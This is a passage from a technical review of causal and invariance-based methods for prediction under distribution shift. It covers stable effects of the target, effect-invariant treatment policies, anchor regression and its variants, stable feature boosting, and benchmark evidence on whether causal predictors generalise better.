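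Every model satisfies this definition if it is read literally, because ψ_e(x) could be the list of all class probabilities in environment e, with ρ_y selecting the probability for class y. But estimating that list would require labels from the new environment. The condition is useful only if ψ_e can be estimated from the inputs alone, which a child of Y with a stable mechanism makes possible.

In Goddard and Xiang's two-class example, Y has the parents X0 and X1, and their influence on Y changes between environments. One child of Y has a stable mechanism:

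X2 := g_Y(X1) + noise

Here g_1 and g_2 are the functions for the two classes, and the noise has mean 0. Among cases with X1 = x, the average of X2 is a mixture of the two class averages, and the two class probabilities must add up to 1:

E[X2 | X1 = x] = g_1(x)·P(Y = 1 | x) + g_2(x)·P(Y = 2 | x)

1 = P(Y = 1 | x) + P(Y = 2 | x)

The learner estimates g_1 and g_2 from the pooled training data and the left side of the first equation from the unlabelled test data. That leaves two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

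P(Y = 1 | x) = (E[X2 | X1 = x] − g_2(x)) / (g_1(x) − g_2(x))

This is the clinic's formula, applied separately at each value of X1. For example, suppose the test is positive for 90% of ill and 20% of healthy patients under 60, and for 80% of ill and 40% of healthy patients over 60. If 27% of the younger patients and 60% of the older patients at a new clinic test positive, then 10% of the younger patients and (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 50% of the older patients are ill.

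The system has no unique solution at any x where g_1(x) = g_2(x), because the average of X2 then doesn't depend on the class. If the two are merely close, a small error in any of the estimates becomes a large error in the probability.

The set S must contain all the other parents of the stable child, and it may include other inputs that are not descendants of Y. In the example, another variable could not replace X1 in S, because the average of X2 given that variable and the class could change between environments. Y may have unrecorded causes, as long as they do not directly affect the chosen child.

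The resulting classifier predicts Y from X1 and does not use an individual's own value of X2. In the new clinic, it would assign every younger patient a 10% chance of disease, whatever the test result. But since the test's mechanism is stable, one can then use Bayes' rule to account for the result. A positive result raises the probability to 33% for a younger patient and to 67% for an older one.

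### More than two classes

With L classes there are L unknown probabilities. Each stable child gives one equation, and the probabilities must add up to 1, which gives another, so Goddard and Xiang require L − 1 stable children. They expect the equations to have a unique solution in general, since different children usually respond to the classes differently.

Ordered classes can easily be an exception. Suppose a disease is mild, moderate or severe, and one blood value averages 1, 2 and 3 in these groups while a second averages 2, 4 and 6. A hospital where every case is moderate has averages of 2 and 4, and so does one where half the cases are mild and half severe. The second average is always twice the first, so it adds no information. More generally, the system for three classes cannot determine their proportions when the three pairs of averages lie on a straight line.

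The number of children is not a strict limit, however. If the whole distribution of a child given its parents is stable, as Goddard and Xiang assume, the average of its square gives another equation. In the example, if the noise in the first blood value has variance 1, the average square of that blood value is 5 when every case is moderate and 6 when half are mild and half severe, so this one value is enough to tell the two hospitals apart. When there are few stable children, Goddard and Xiang instead assume that the class probabilities follow a standard logistic formula and choose its parameters to fit the equations as closely as possible, which can work with a single child.

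Their algorithm scores different choices of children and inputs, so the user does not need to know which children are stable. The score is the error rate that the classifier's own probabilities imply for the test data, plus a penalty if a child's average residual differs between training environments. The implied error rate is accurate only if the chosen children are stable. If one of them changes only in the test environment, the penalty does not reflect the change, and the classifier may assign high probabilities to wrong labels.

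### Simulations and the light tunnel

Goddard and Xiang first simulated models in which Y had two classes, one to five parents and one child with a stable mechanism. Between training and test, they changed both the distribution of the parents and their influence on Y. Their method was right about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and 50% for stabilised regression, which rarely found an acceptable set of inputs and otherwise could only guess.

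In further simulations with two to six classes, the method again had the highest accuracy, whether Y had as many stable children as classes or only one, though its accuracy was lower with only one. All these simulations favoured the method, because the mechanisms of Y's children never changed.

The physical test used the light tunnel described earlier, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and light sensors. The target was the brightness of the lamp's green component, divided into three levels. This brightness varied within a low range in one environment, a medium range in another and a high range in the third, while the mechanisms producing its effects stayed the same. Goddard and Xiang tested on each environment in turn, after training on the other two. They drew 750 of the 1,000 observations from each environment and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

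The neural-network version of their method had the highest accuracy in all three tests. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network reached at most about 50% when tested on the low or high range, and only 25% on the medium range, less than the 33% expected from random guessing. Stabilised regression did poorly throughout.

This is better evidence than the simulations, since nobody programmed the sensors to follow the method's equations. But it is close to the simplest case, because the experimenters choose the brightness at random, so it has no causes among the inputs, and the environments differ in its base rate. Dividing the brightness into levels may also disturb the stability slightly, because the sensors respond to the exact brightness, and its distribution within a level may differ between environments.

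### How much depends on the stable effect

These methods need more from the new environment than an ordinary invariant predictor does. A hospital can apply an invariant rule to its first patient, but it can estimate a new base rate only after it has collected many test results, and the base rate must stay the same in the meantime. In Du and Xiang's analysis, the part of the error that comes from this step shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled cases, so halving it takes four times as many. (Methods that adapt unstable inputs with pseudo-labels also use unlabelled test data, but they need a stable predictor to start from.)

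Exact stability is the more worrying requirement. Suppose the second clinic's test has become slightly worse and is now positive for 25% of healthy patients instead of 20%. With a true base rate of 10%, the share of positive results is 31.5%, and the formula gives a base rate of 16%. The corrected model then predicts a 47% probability of disease after a positive result, when the true probability is 29%. This is still much better than the uncorrected model's 82%, but a modest change in the test has caused a large error. Goddard and Xiang's general bound on the test error includes a term for such changes, but they leave it to future work to extend the method to mechanisms that are only approximately stable.

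Du and Xiang examined a similar problem in simulations where they changed every mechanism except that of one child of Y, then gradually changed that one too. Mild changes to it had little effect on the median error, but the errors soon varied much more across simulated models. A user who relied on a slightly unstable child would therefore often still predict well, but occasionally very badly.

A learner often cannot detect the problem from unlabelled data. In the running example with s = 15, suppose that the noise in X2 rises from 1 to 17. The residuals of X2 given X1 then have variance 32, the same as if the noise in Y had risen to 31. The adapted rule puts a weight of 31/32 on X2 and has an error of 16, slightly worse than the error of 15 for both the pooled rule and "predict X1". If there are more stable effects than the equations require, the learner can at least check them against each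 other. For example, if two medical tests imply base rates of 16% and 5% in large samples, at least one of the tests must have changed.

The choice between these methods and an invariant set therefore depends on which mechanism is more likely to stay the same. A laboratory test made by one manufacturer may well work the same way in every hospital while the causes of the disease differ. If instead the mechanism of Y is reliable and the effects of Y depend on local practice, the parents of Y are the safer inputs.

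### Keeping only the effect of a treatment fixed

To choose between two treatments, a doctor only needs to know which would lead to the better outcome for a given patient, and may not need to predict the outcome Y itself. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, therefore require only part of the outcome's mechanism to be stable. They call a set of recorded variables effect-invariant if the average effect of the treatment, given those variables, is the same in every environment.

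In their example, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, U is unrecorded, and e is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other:

U := noise,  X := e·U + noise,  Y := 2e + X + U + T·(1 + X) + noise

The environment affects Y directly, so no set of inputs is invariant. All noise terms are standard normal, and the treatment depends only on X and chance. The average outcomes for patients with X = x are then as follows.

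| | e = 1 | e = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 2 + 1.5·x | −2 + 0.5·x |
| Treated | 3 + 2.5·x | −1 + 1.5·x |
| Effect of treatment | 1 + x | 1 + x |

The outcomes differ greatly between the environments, but the effect of the treatment does not. If higher values of Y are better, the best policy based on X in both environments is to treat everyone with X above −1. In a sample from this model, a test for full invariance given X rejected it at the usual 5% level (p = 0.01). Saengkyongam and colleagues' test for effect-invariance did not reject (p = 0.64).

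They prove that a set is effect-invariant exactly when the average outcome splits into two terms that add up:

average of Y given x and treatment t = ψ(x, t) + ν(x, e)

Only the first term depends on the treatment, and only the second depends on the environment. Goddard and Xiang also divide the relation between inputs and target into a fixed part and a varying part, but they have to estimate the varying part to predict Y. Here a decision-maker can ignore the varying part because it is the same for every treatment. The recorded variables therefore don't need to include any effects of Y. Unlabelled data from the new environment are needed only to choose between several effect-invariant sets.

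If effect-invariance in training also holds in the new environment, the resulting policy does at least as well there on average as giving everyone the single best treatment for that environment. It also has the best worst-case performance of all policies if, in some possible environment, the remaining variables don't help in choosing a treatment.

Saengkyongam and colleagues show that a variable that modifies the treatment's effect can go unrecorded without harm if it is independent of the recorded modifiers and has the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise, it must still be recorded. The gene in the earlier drug example violates the second condition because the share of carriers differed between the two populations.

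Effect-invariance also depends on the scale of measurement. If a drug halves the risk of death in every environment, the risk ratio is invariant, but the risk difference varies, since the drug saves 10 patients in 100 where the risk is 20% and only 2 in 100 where it is 4%. A weaker condition requires only that the best treatment for each patient be the same in every environment, but Saengkyongam and colleagues note that this is not enough for their guarantees.

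The requirement can also be too strict. In another example from Saengkyongam and colleagues, two recorded variables help to predict an unrecorded one that modifies the treatment effect. If the strength of this relation varies across environments, even if only between 0.9 and 1, a set containing these two variables is not effect-invariant. They acknowledge that a policy should still use both variables, because they provide valuable information in every environment.

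## What is lost by ignoring unstable relations

An invariant predictor gives up accuracy to protect against changes that may never happen. In the training environments of the running example, "predict X1" has on average sixteen times the squared error of the pooled rule. Under certain premises, an invariant predictor does best in the worst case, which is the usual justification for using one. But worst-case performance is little guide to performance in a typical environment.

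### The worst-case argument

Bühlmann states the argument for linear models. Of all linear rules, the one with the causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case error over environments that do not act on Y directly or change the mechanism linking the inputs to Y. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same class of environments as all interventions on the inputs, of any strength. No such intervention can increase the error of the causal rule, but for any other linear rule, some intervention makes the error arbitrarily large, as in the running example.

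The causal rule is guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case error only if the mechanism of Y stays fixed and the changes to the inputs are unbounded. If the mechanism changes, the causal rule can do worse than always predicting 0, as it did in Du and Xiang's example. If the changes to the inputs are bounded, another rule may have a smaller worst-case error.

To see how large the changes have to be, let s be 15 in the running example and let the strength of the link from Y to X2 vary:

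X2 := c·Y + N(0, 1)

The pooled rule, (1/16)·X1 + (15/16)·X2, comes from training data with c = 1. In an environment with a different c, its mean squared error is

13.18·(1 − c)² + 15·(1 − 0.9375·c)² + 0.88

The error of "predict X1" is always 15. The last column of the table shows the error of the best rule for each environment. A learner could find that rule only with data from that environment.

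| c | Pooled rule | Predict X1 | Best rule for this c |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 110 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 29.1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 15 | 3.2 |
| 1 (training) | 0.94 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 15 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 15 | 0.25 |

The pooled rule is better when c is between about 0.30 and 1.76 and worse outside this range. If we know that c will stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the pooled rule is the better choice even for the worst case, because its error never exceeds 8.4 in that range.

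In this model, the argument for "predict X1" holds even if changes in c are limited, as long as c can fall to 0. At c = 0, the link between Y and X2 breaks completely, so X2 contains no information about Y and no rule can have an error below 15. "Predict X1" therefore has the smallest possible worst-case error, even if c never leaves the range from 0 to 2.

### The typical case

Subbaswamy and colleagues analysed this trade-off for linear models that have normally distributed noise and some links of varying strength. They prove that a stable predictor has the same error in every environment. It matches the best possible rule where the unstable links have zero strength. With a single unstable link, the error of the best rule approaches zero as the link gets stronger. Ignoring an unstable input therefore adds the most error where that input is most informative, as the last two columns of the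 table show.

Average errors depend on how often each environment occurs. If c varies around 1 with standard deviation τ, the average error of the pooled rule is 0.94 + 26.4·τ², which is below 15 when τ is less than 0.73. At τ = 0.4, the average is 5.2, but if c is normally distributed, the pooled rule does worse than "predict X1" in about 7% of environments.

The linear rule with the lowest average error falls between these two rules, giving X2 a weight of 15/(16 + 30·τ²) and X1 the rest. At τ = 0.73, where the pooled rule and "predict X1" both average 15, it gives X2 a weight of 0.47 and X1 a weight of 0.53, and its average error is only 8. The weight on X2 shrinks as τ grows but never reaches zero, so in this model dropping X2 is never best on average. Pooled learning would find this rule if c varied as much in the training environments as it does later, but c was always 1 in training,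 so the data contain no information about τ.

Subbaswamy and colleagues ran a similar simulation, in which they drew the strength of an unstable link from normal distributions of varying spread, centred on its training value. The predictor that used the unstable link had a lower average error than the stable predictor for about the narrowest two thirds of the spreads they tried, but its largest error was higher at every spread.

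They also measured the trade-off on real data in 2019, using the hourly bicycle rentals described earlier. They trained random forests on one season at a time, once with all the weather inputs and once with only humidity and wind speed, which a search had selected as an invariant set. They then tested both models on the other three seasons and repeated this with 100 random splits of the data.

| | All inputs | Invariant inputs |
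|---|---|---|
| Median error in the training season | 37 | 41 |
| Average error in new seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of errors in new seasons | 105 | 35 |

The model with all inputs was better on average, even in seasons it had not seen. But its errors varied three times as much, with a range of 105 compared with 35 for the invariant model. Its worst error must also have been higher, because it was at least 105, while the invariant model's errors averaged 58 and so could not exceed 93. The comparison slightly favours the invariant model, because its inputs were chosen using held-out data from all four seasons, including those used for testing. Four seasons are also too few to tell how often a very bad season would occur.

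### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed anchor regression, a method between these extremes. They argue that exact invariance is too conservative because real changes are seldom arbitrarily large. Anchor regression lets the user choose how large a change to guard against. It requires an anchor, which is a recorded variable, such as the environment label, that produces differences in the data and that none of the other variables affect. The method needs the anchor only in training.

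Within one environment, the mean squared error of a rule is the variance of its errors plus the square of their mean. With environment labels as anchors, anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

(average variance of the errors within environments) + γ × (average squared mean error of the environments)

where both averages weight each environment by its share of the data. For a numerical anchor, the second term is the part of the error that a linear regression on the anchor can predict, and the first term is the rest. The computation is simple, because it amounts to multiplying the part of each variable that the anchor predicts by √γ and then running an ordinary regression.

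Three values of γ give familiar methods. The earlier model W → X1 → Y, with an unrecorded common cause H, illustrates this. If W is the anchor and has variance 1, the coefficient on X1 is 1 + 1/(2 + γ).

- At γ = 0, the coefficient is 1.5. The method ignores all differences due to the anchor, as if one had first adjusted every variable for W.
- At γ = 1, it is 1.33, the same as in ordinary least-squares regression on the pooled data.
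- As γ grows without limit, it approaches 1, the causal effect of X1 on Y. This is the result of instrumental-variable regression, an econometric method for estimating effects despite hidden common causes.

An instrument must affect Y only through the inputs and be unrelated to the hidden causes. An anchor may also act directly on Y or on the hidden variables. In that case, anchor regression no longer recovers the causal coefficients, but it still gives a guarantee about prediction. Bühlmann says such methods provide a "diluted form of causality" under weaker assumptions.

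The guarantee is that the minimised quantity equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts act on the same variables as the training shifts, in the same combinations, and are up to √γ times as large. A version of the running example shows how this works. Let s be 15 and suppose that the two training environments differ only in the intercept of X2:

X2 := Y + m + N(0, 1), with m = 1 in one environment and m = −1 in the other

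Anchor regression gives X2 a weight of 15/(16 + γ) and X1 the rest. The table shows the resulting errors in new environments.

| γ | Weight on X2 | Error at m = 0 | Error at m = 3 | Error at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 8.8 | 88.8 |
| 1 (pooled) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 8.0 | 78.8 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 38.8 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

As the guarantee implies, γ = 9 gives the smallest error for a shift of 3, and γ = 100 for a shift of 10. "Predict X1" is the best choice only for unlimited shifts. If the anchor and all other variables are normally distributed, γ can also be interpreted in terms of probability. For example, the coefficients for γ = 3.84 minimise the error level that the rule stays below for 95% of the anchor's values.

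The guarantee covers only shifts like those in training. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) points out that, with this restriction, the training data determine both the worst-case error and the rule that minimises it. If the link from Y to X2 reverses (c = −1), which the guarantee does not cover, the rule for γ = 9 in the table has an error of 60. In the original running example, where the environments differ only in variance, all the mean errors are zero, so γ has no effect and anchor regression always returns the pooled rule.

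Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), which Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb published in 2026, extends the approach to changes in variance. Its loss is the error in a reference environment plus γ times the average amount by which the errors in the training environments exceed it. In the original running example, with s = 10 as the reference, minimising this loss is equivalent to training at s = 10 + 5·γ. A larger γ therefore increases the weight on X2, which is the better predictor when s is large. Invariant risk minimisation uses the same two environments but removes X2 entirely because of the change in s between them, whereas DRIG uses that change to protect against further increases in s.

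*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) extends anchor regression from linear rules to boosted decision trees to make predictions about intensive-care patients in new hospitals.

### Rare but large shifts

Anchor regression measures the training shifts by their average square, which can describe them poorly if a few environments differ much more than the rest. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of environments the first input shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second input shifts by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so anchor regression treats them alike. Protecting against the rare shift of 3 requires γ = 10, but this also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, which never shifted by more than 1. The extra protection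 makes predictions less accurate in the common environments.

To remedy this, Londschien replaces the average squared mean error with its average over the worst share α of environments, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance. With α = 10%, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts in the example. If α is no larger than the share of the rarest environment, the method at γ = 1 protects against every training shift, its opposite and all mixtures of these.

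Minimising the total error in the worst environments would give more weight to environments where Y is noisy, although no rule can remove this noise. Londschien avoids this problem by applying the worst-case average only to each environment's mean error. The problem partly remains in finite samples, because a small or noisy environment can have a large mean error by chance and so appear to be among the worst. The method also has no advantage when the shifts follow a bell-shaped or similar "elliptical" distribution, because it is then equivalent to ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ.

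### Synthetic environments

All these methods need data that differ in some recorded way. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can do with data from a single environment and no anchor.

If Y is a function of its parents plus independent noise, the causal rule's errors are equally large, on average, whether it predicts a high or low value. A rule that uses an effect of Y often lacks this property. To check a rule for it, the method creates synthetic environments by reweighting the data according to the rule's own predictions, for example by keeping only the cases with predictions below some threshold. If the mean squared error is the same at every threshold, the rule passes. Otherwise the method squares the discrepancies, averages them over thresholds, and adds the result, multiplied by λ, to the ordinary error.

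Yang and colleagues tested this on a model similar to the running example:

Y := 2·X1 + noise,  X2 := 0.5·Y + noise

They trained on this model and then changed only the mechanism of X2. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Mechanism of X2 in the test | Pooled rule | With penalty (λ = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.86 | 4.01 |
| −0.5·Y + noise | 9.17 | 4.03 |
| Y + 3 × noise | 8.93 | 4.02 |
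| −Y + noise | 13.86 | 4.01 |

The penalised rule nearly equals the causal rule, "predict 2·X1". Its price is a 40% higher error when nothing changes.

The noise in this model is deliberately unusual, with values that cluster around two points. With normally distributed variables, the errors of the pooled rule are independent of the inputs, so the pooled rule passes the check. In a single environment of the running example, the method would therefore return the pooled rule for every λ. Yang and colleagues also propose a version for several environments, which applies the check within each one. For linear rules and normally distributed variables, a rule passes if its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions in every environment. IRMv1 imposes the same condition, so in the running example "predict X1" is the only linear rule that depends on the inputs and passes.

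The proof that the single-environment method finds the causal rule assumes that no rule that passes the check makes predictions correlated with the noise in Y. Hidden common causes can violate this assumption, which cannot be tested with data from one environment. Without it, the method is still guaranteed to guard against some changes in how often different input values occur, but only if P(Y | inputs) stays the same, so the guarantee does not cover the changes in the table.

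They also used the methods to predict one gene's activity in single cells from the activity of nine other genes. The training data came from untreated cells and from up to ten experiments that each suppressed one of the ten genes. The test data came from 50 experiments that suppressed other genes. The table shows the largest error across these 50 experiments.

| Suppression experiments in training | Pooled | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG + synthetic environments |
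|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | – | – | 0.74 | – |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Synthetic environments helped most when few real ones were available. With more training experiments, the pooled rule made up much of the difference without any penalty. The comparison favours the robust methods in two ways. The table reports each method's results at the settings that did best on the test data, and nobody yet has a reliable way to choose λ without such data. The 50 test experiments were also those in which a regression trained on untreated cells had the largest errors, so the results do not show how much accuracy robust methods lose in a typical experiment.

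### Reusing unstable inputs in a new environment

A learner with unlabelled data from the new environment does not have to decide in advance how much to rely on an unstable input. When c is −1 in the running example, X2 is as informative about Y as it was in training, but the relation has the opposite sign. In that environment, the pooled rule has an error of 110, the rule "predict X1" has an error of 15, and the best rule has an error of 0.94.

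The learner can find this rule without any values of Y. X1 affects X2 only through Y, and a unit of X1 always adds one unit to Y, so the slope of X2 on X1 in the new data is c. The residual variance of that regression then gives the variance of the noise in X2, provided the noise in Y still has variance 15. With c = −1, the best rule is (X1 − 15·X2)/16.

In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed stable feature boosting, a general method of this kind for classification. It treats a stable model's predictions as imperfect labels for the new data and uses them to relearn how the unstable features relate to the label. In Colored MNIST, for example, the stable feature is the digit, which agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The colour is unstable and agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test environment.

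1. Use the stable model to give each new image a provisional label, or pseudo-label. If the digit indicates 1, the pseudo-label is 1 with probability 75%.
2. Work out how accurate the pseudo-labels are from the stable model's own probabilities. Here they are right with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% in both classes.
3. Train a second model to predict the pseudo-label from the colour. Among images whose colour indicates 1, 40% have the pseudo-label 1.
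4. Correct this figure for the errors in the pseudo-labels. With accuracies ε0 and ε1 for the two classes, the corrected probability is (0.4 + ε0 − 1)/(ε0 + ε1 − 1) = 0.025/0.25 = 10%, which is the true value.
5. Combine the two models by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of the label, which are 1 here. If digit and colour both indicate 1, the odds are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, so the probability of label 1 is 25%.

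The combined model is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the digit alone. The correction in step 4 has the same form as the formula for the second clinic's base rate, with the pseudo-label replacing the medical test. The correction works for any stable model that is better than chance, but if the model is only slightly better, the divisor is small and the method needs more data.

The second model has to learn from the unstable features alone. If it also received the stable prediction as input, it could reproduce the pseudo-labels perfectly and would learn nothing about the colour.

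### When the unstable features share more than the label

The method assumes that, within each environment, the stable features C and the unstable features V are independent given the label Y. This holds when the unstable features are effects of Y and have no other connection to the stable ones, as in the graphs C → Y → V and C ← Y → V. It fails in V ← C → Y, for example when an animal's species affects both its label and its background.

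Eastwood and colleagues use a small example to show that the assumption cannot simply be dropped. Let S and U be independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let the label be either S·U or S·(1 − U). Both labels have the same relation to S, and the unlabelled data are identical, so no method could tell the two cases apart, even though U is related to the label in opposite ways. Stable feature boosting would do no harm here, because the pseudo-labels are unrelated to U and it would keep the stable prediction.

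Other violations can reduce accuracy. Suppose that in a new Colored MNIST environment, the colour matches the digit 70% of the time and has no further connection to the label. The colour then agrees with the label 60% of the time. But the pseudo-labels come from the digit, so they agree with the colour more often than they would if colour and digit were connected only through the label. As a result, the corrected estimate of the colour's accuracy is 90%. The combined model follows the colour whenever it conflicts with the digit, and its accuracy falls from 75% to 60%.

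The stable model's probabilities must also be right. If it gave its predictions a probability of 85% instead of 75% in the original test environment, step 4 would give 21% instead of 10%. The combined model would then always follow the digit, and the whole gain would disappear. Eastwood and colleagues recalibrate the stable model after training. They consider the need for a stable, calibrated predictor to be perhaps the greatest obstacle to using the method.

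In experiments from 2023, stable feature boosting reached 88% accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 70% for invariant risk minimisation, 28% for pooled learning and 90% for a model trained on labelled test data. Stable feature boosting also did well on an artificial dataset that violates the independence assumption, with 89% against 70% for invariant risk minimisation. The researchers suggest that the violation may have been mild or that a weaker assumption may be enough. A simpler possibility is that the network learned a feature that satisfies the assumption. In that dataset, the label affects whether the unstable input differs from the stable one, and whether they differ is independent of the stable input given the label. The training penalty on dependent features would encourage the network to use this difference as its feature.

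PACS is a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each style served in turn as the new environment. Nobody knows whether the independence assumption holds for these images. Adapting to the unlabelled test images raised accuracy by two to three percentage points in every style, for example from 69.7% to 71.8% on sketches. On medical images from the Camelyon17 dataset, stable feature boosting and the methods it was compared with did about equally well once all were properly tuned.

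## Whether invariant predictors do better on real data

Some of the earliest evidence for the approach outside simulations came from yeast. Biologists had deleted one gene at a time and measured the activity of the other genes in each altered strain. In work published in 2016, Peters and colleagues treated the unaltered yeast as one environment and the deletion strains as another, and used invariant causal prediction (ICP) to look for the causes of each gene's activity. They held back some of the deletions to check the results. If ICP correctly identifies gene A as a cause of gene B's activity, B's activity should change markedly in the strain without A.

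ICP identified only a few pairs of genes, but held-out gene-deletion experiments confirmed most of them, and Meinshausen and colleagues reported a further validation on yeast in the same year. This check is unusually direct because the experiments show what deleting a gene does. However, it tests whether a causal claim is true, not whether a predictor built on causes has a smaller error in a new environment. The few correct pairs also provide little information about the many causal relations that ICP left out.

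A later attempt on human cells went less well. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) took ten highly active genes in a human cell line and picked one at random as the target. They trained on data from untreated cells and three intervention experiments. ICP rejected every set of inputs, so they instead fitted a model to each of the 512 subsets of the other nine genes. They describe the system as highly confounded, with many unobserved variables.

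### Image benchmarks

Machine learning researchers call prediction in unseen environments domain generalisation. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for it with seven image datasets and nine algorithms. Earlier studies had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so nobody could compare their results fairly. Under equal conditions, carefully implemented pooled learning matched the best results on all the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped to develop invariant risk minimisation (IRM) a year earlier, so they were not hostile to the causal approach.

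Later benchmarks have not overturned this result. In its review of DomainBed, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most previously reported gains to inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. It also describes WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and tissue samples, on which even methods that excel on artificial tasks still have substantial performance gaps.

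### Causal inputs against all inputs

DomainBed compared learning methods. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, instead tested whether an ordinary model does better in a new environment if its only inputs are causes of the target. They used 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In the diabetes task, for example, the environments are groups of people defined by race.

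The researchers labelled the inputs by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted an input as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. For diabetes, these inputs included education and former smoking. A wider "arguably causal" selection added inputs such as obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from insulin therapy. They listed high blood pressure separately, as a likely effect of diabetes. The causal selections often contained very few inputs.

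| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used all inputs had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal inputs came second, and those that used only the causal inputs came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the more common label.

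In seven tasks, the model with all inputs lost significantly less accuracy in a new environment than the model with only causal inputs. The model with only causal inputs lost less in just one task, hospital mortality, because it always predicted the majority label.

The most interesting results for the theory come from the five tasks whose inputs included effects of the target. Used alone, these effects predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. This is expected if some of these effects have stable mechanisms and so belong to the stable blanket.

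Methods designed to find invariant relations did not help either. Nastl and Hardt could run IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks that had at least two large enough training environments. None improved on a standard model with the arguably causal inputs. ICP found causes in only one of six tasks. Another causal search algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of their unemployment, which reverses the causal direction.

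Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, though they don't claim to have refuted the theory. They also conclude that supporters of causal methods should now produce real benchmarks on which these methods succeed. They add that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee, but much less in California.

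### Five objections

Defenders of invariant prediction can object to these studies in several ways. The two studies differ in which objections they can answer.

| Objection | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Nastl and Hardt |
|---|---|---|
| The causal labels are wrong | Not relevant, as nobody labelled inputs | Answered for one wrong label at a time |
| Some causes are missing from the data | Open | Open |
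| The shifts were too mild | Open | Open |
| There were too few training environments | Open | Answered for hand-picked inputs, open for learning methods |
| The models were tuned on the wrong data | Largely answered | Open |

To check for inputs wrongly labeled as causal or non-causal, Nastl and Hardt removed causal inputs one at a time and added other inputs to the arguably causal set one at a time. They also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. With few exceptions, all in one task, no subset did significantly better than the full set.

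The random subsets are a good check for a single harmful input, because about half of them leave it out if each input has an even chance of inclusion. In the exceptions, the task was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, and every subset that beat the full set lacked the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so accuracy improved when the model ignored a cause. But if a predictor had to drop ten particular inputs to improve, only about one random subset in a thousand would leave out all ten, and 500 draws would probably not include one.

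*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much the relation between each input and the target changes between environments. It looks at three tasks, chosen because causal inputs did especially badly there. In these tasks, the relation changed most for many of the inputs labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task and age in a task about public health insurance. It hardly changed for many inputs without a causal label. This helps explain why a model with all inputs did better.

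Machlanski and colleagues see this as a sign of wrong labels or unrecorded common causes. If each plotted value describes a single input, there is a third possible explanation. A stable mechanism guarantees that Y's distribution given all its parents is invariant, but its distribution given only one parent can still change. Suppose Y := X1 + X3 + noise, with X1 and X3 independent, and the average of X3 rises from 0 to 2. The average of Y given X1 then also rises by 2, even though both labels are right and there are no unrecorded common causes.

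Their simulation also deserves a closer look. They generate data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the "causal" input, r stands for the "non-causal" inputs, and s is 1 in training. With one input r, a = b = 1 and all variances equal to 1, a model that uses both inputs has a mean squared error of 1 when s stays at 1, and 5 when s becomes −1. A model that uses only x has an error of 2 in both cases. But r appears in the equation for y, so under the usual definition r is a cause too. What the simulation really shows is that a stable cause is safer than an unstable one.

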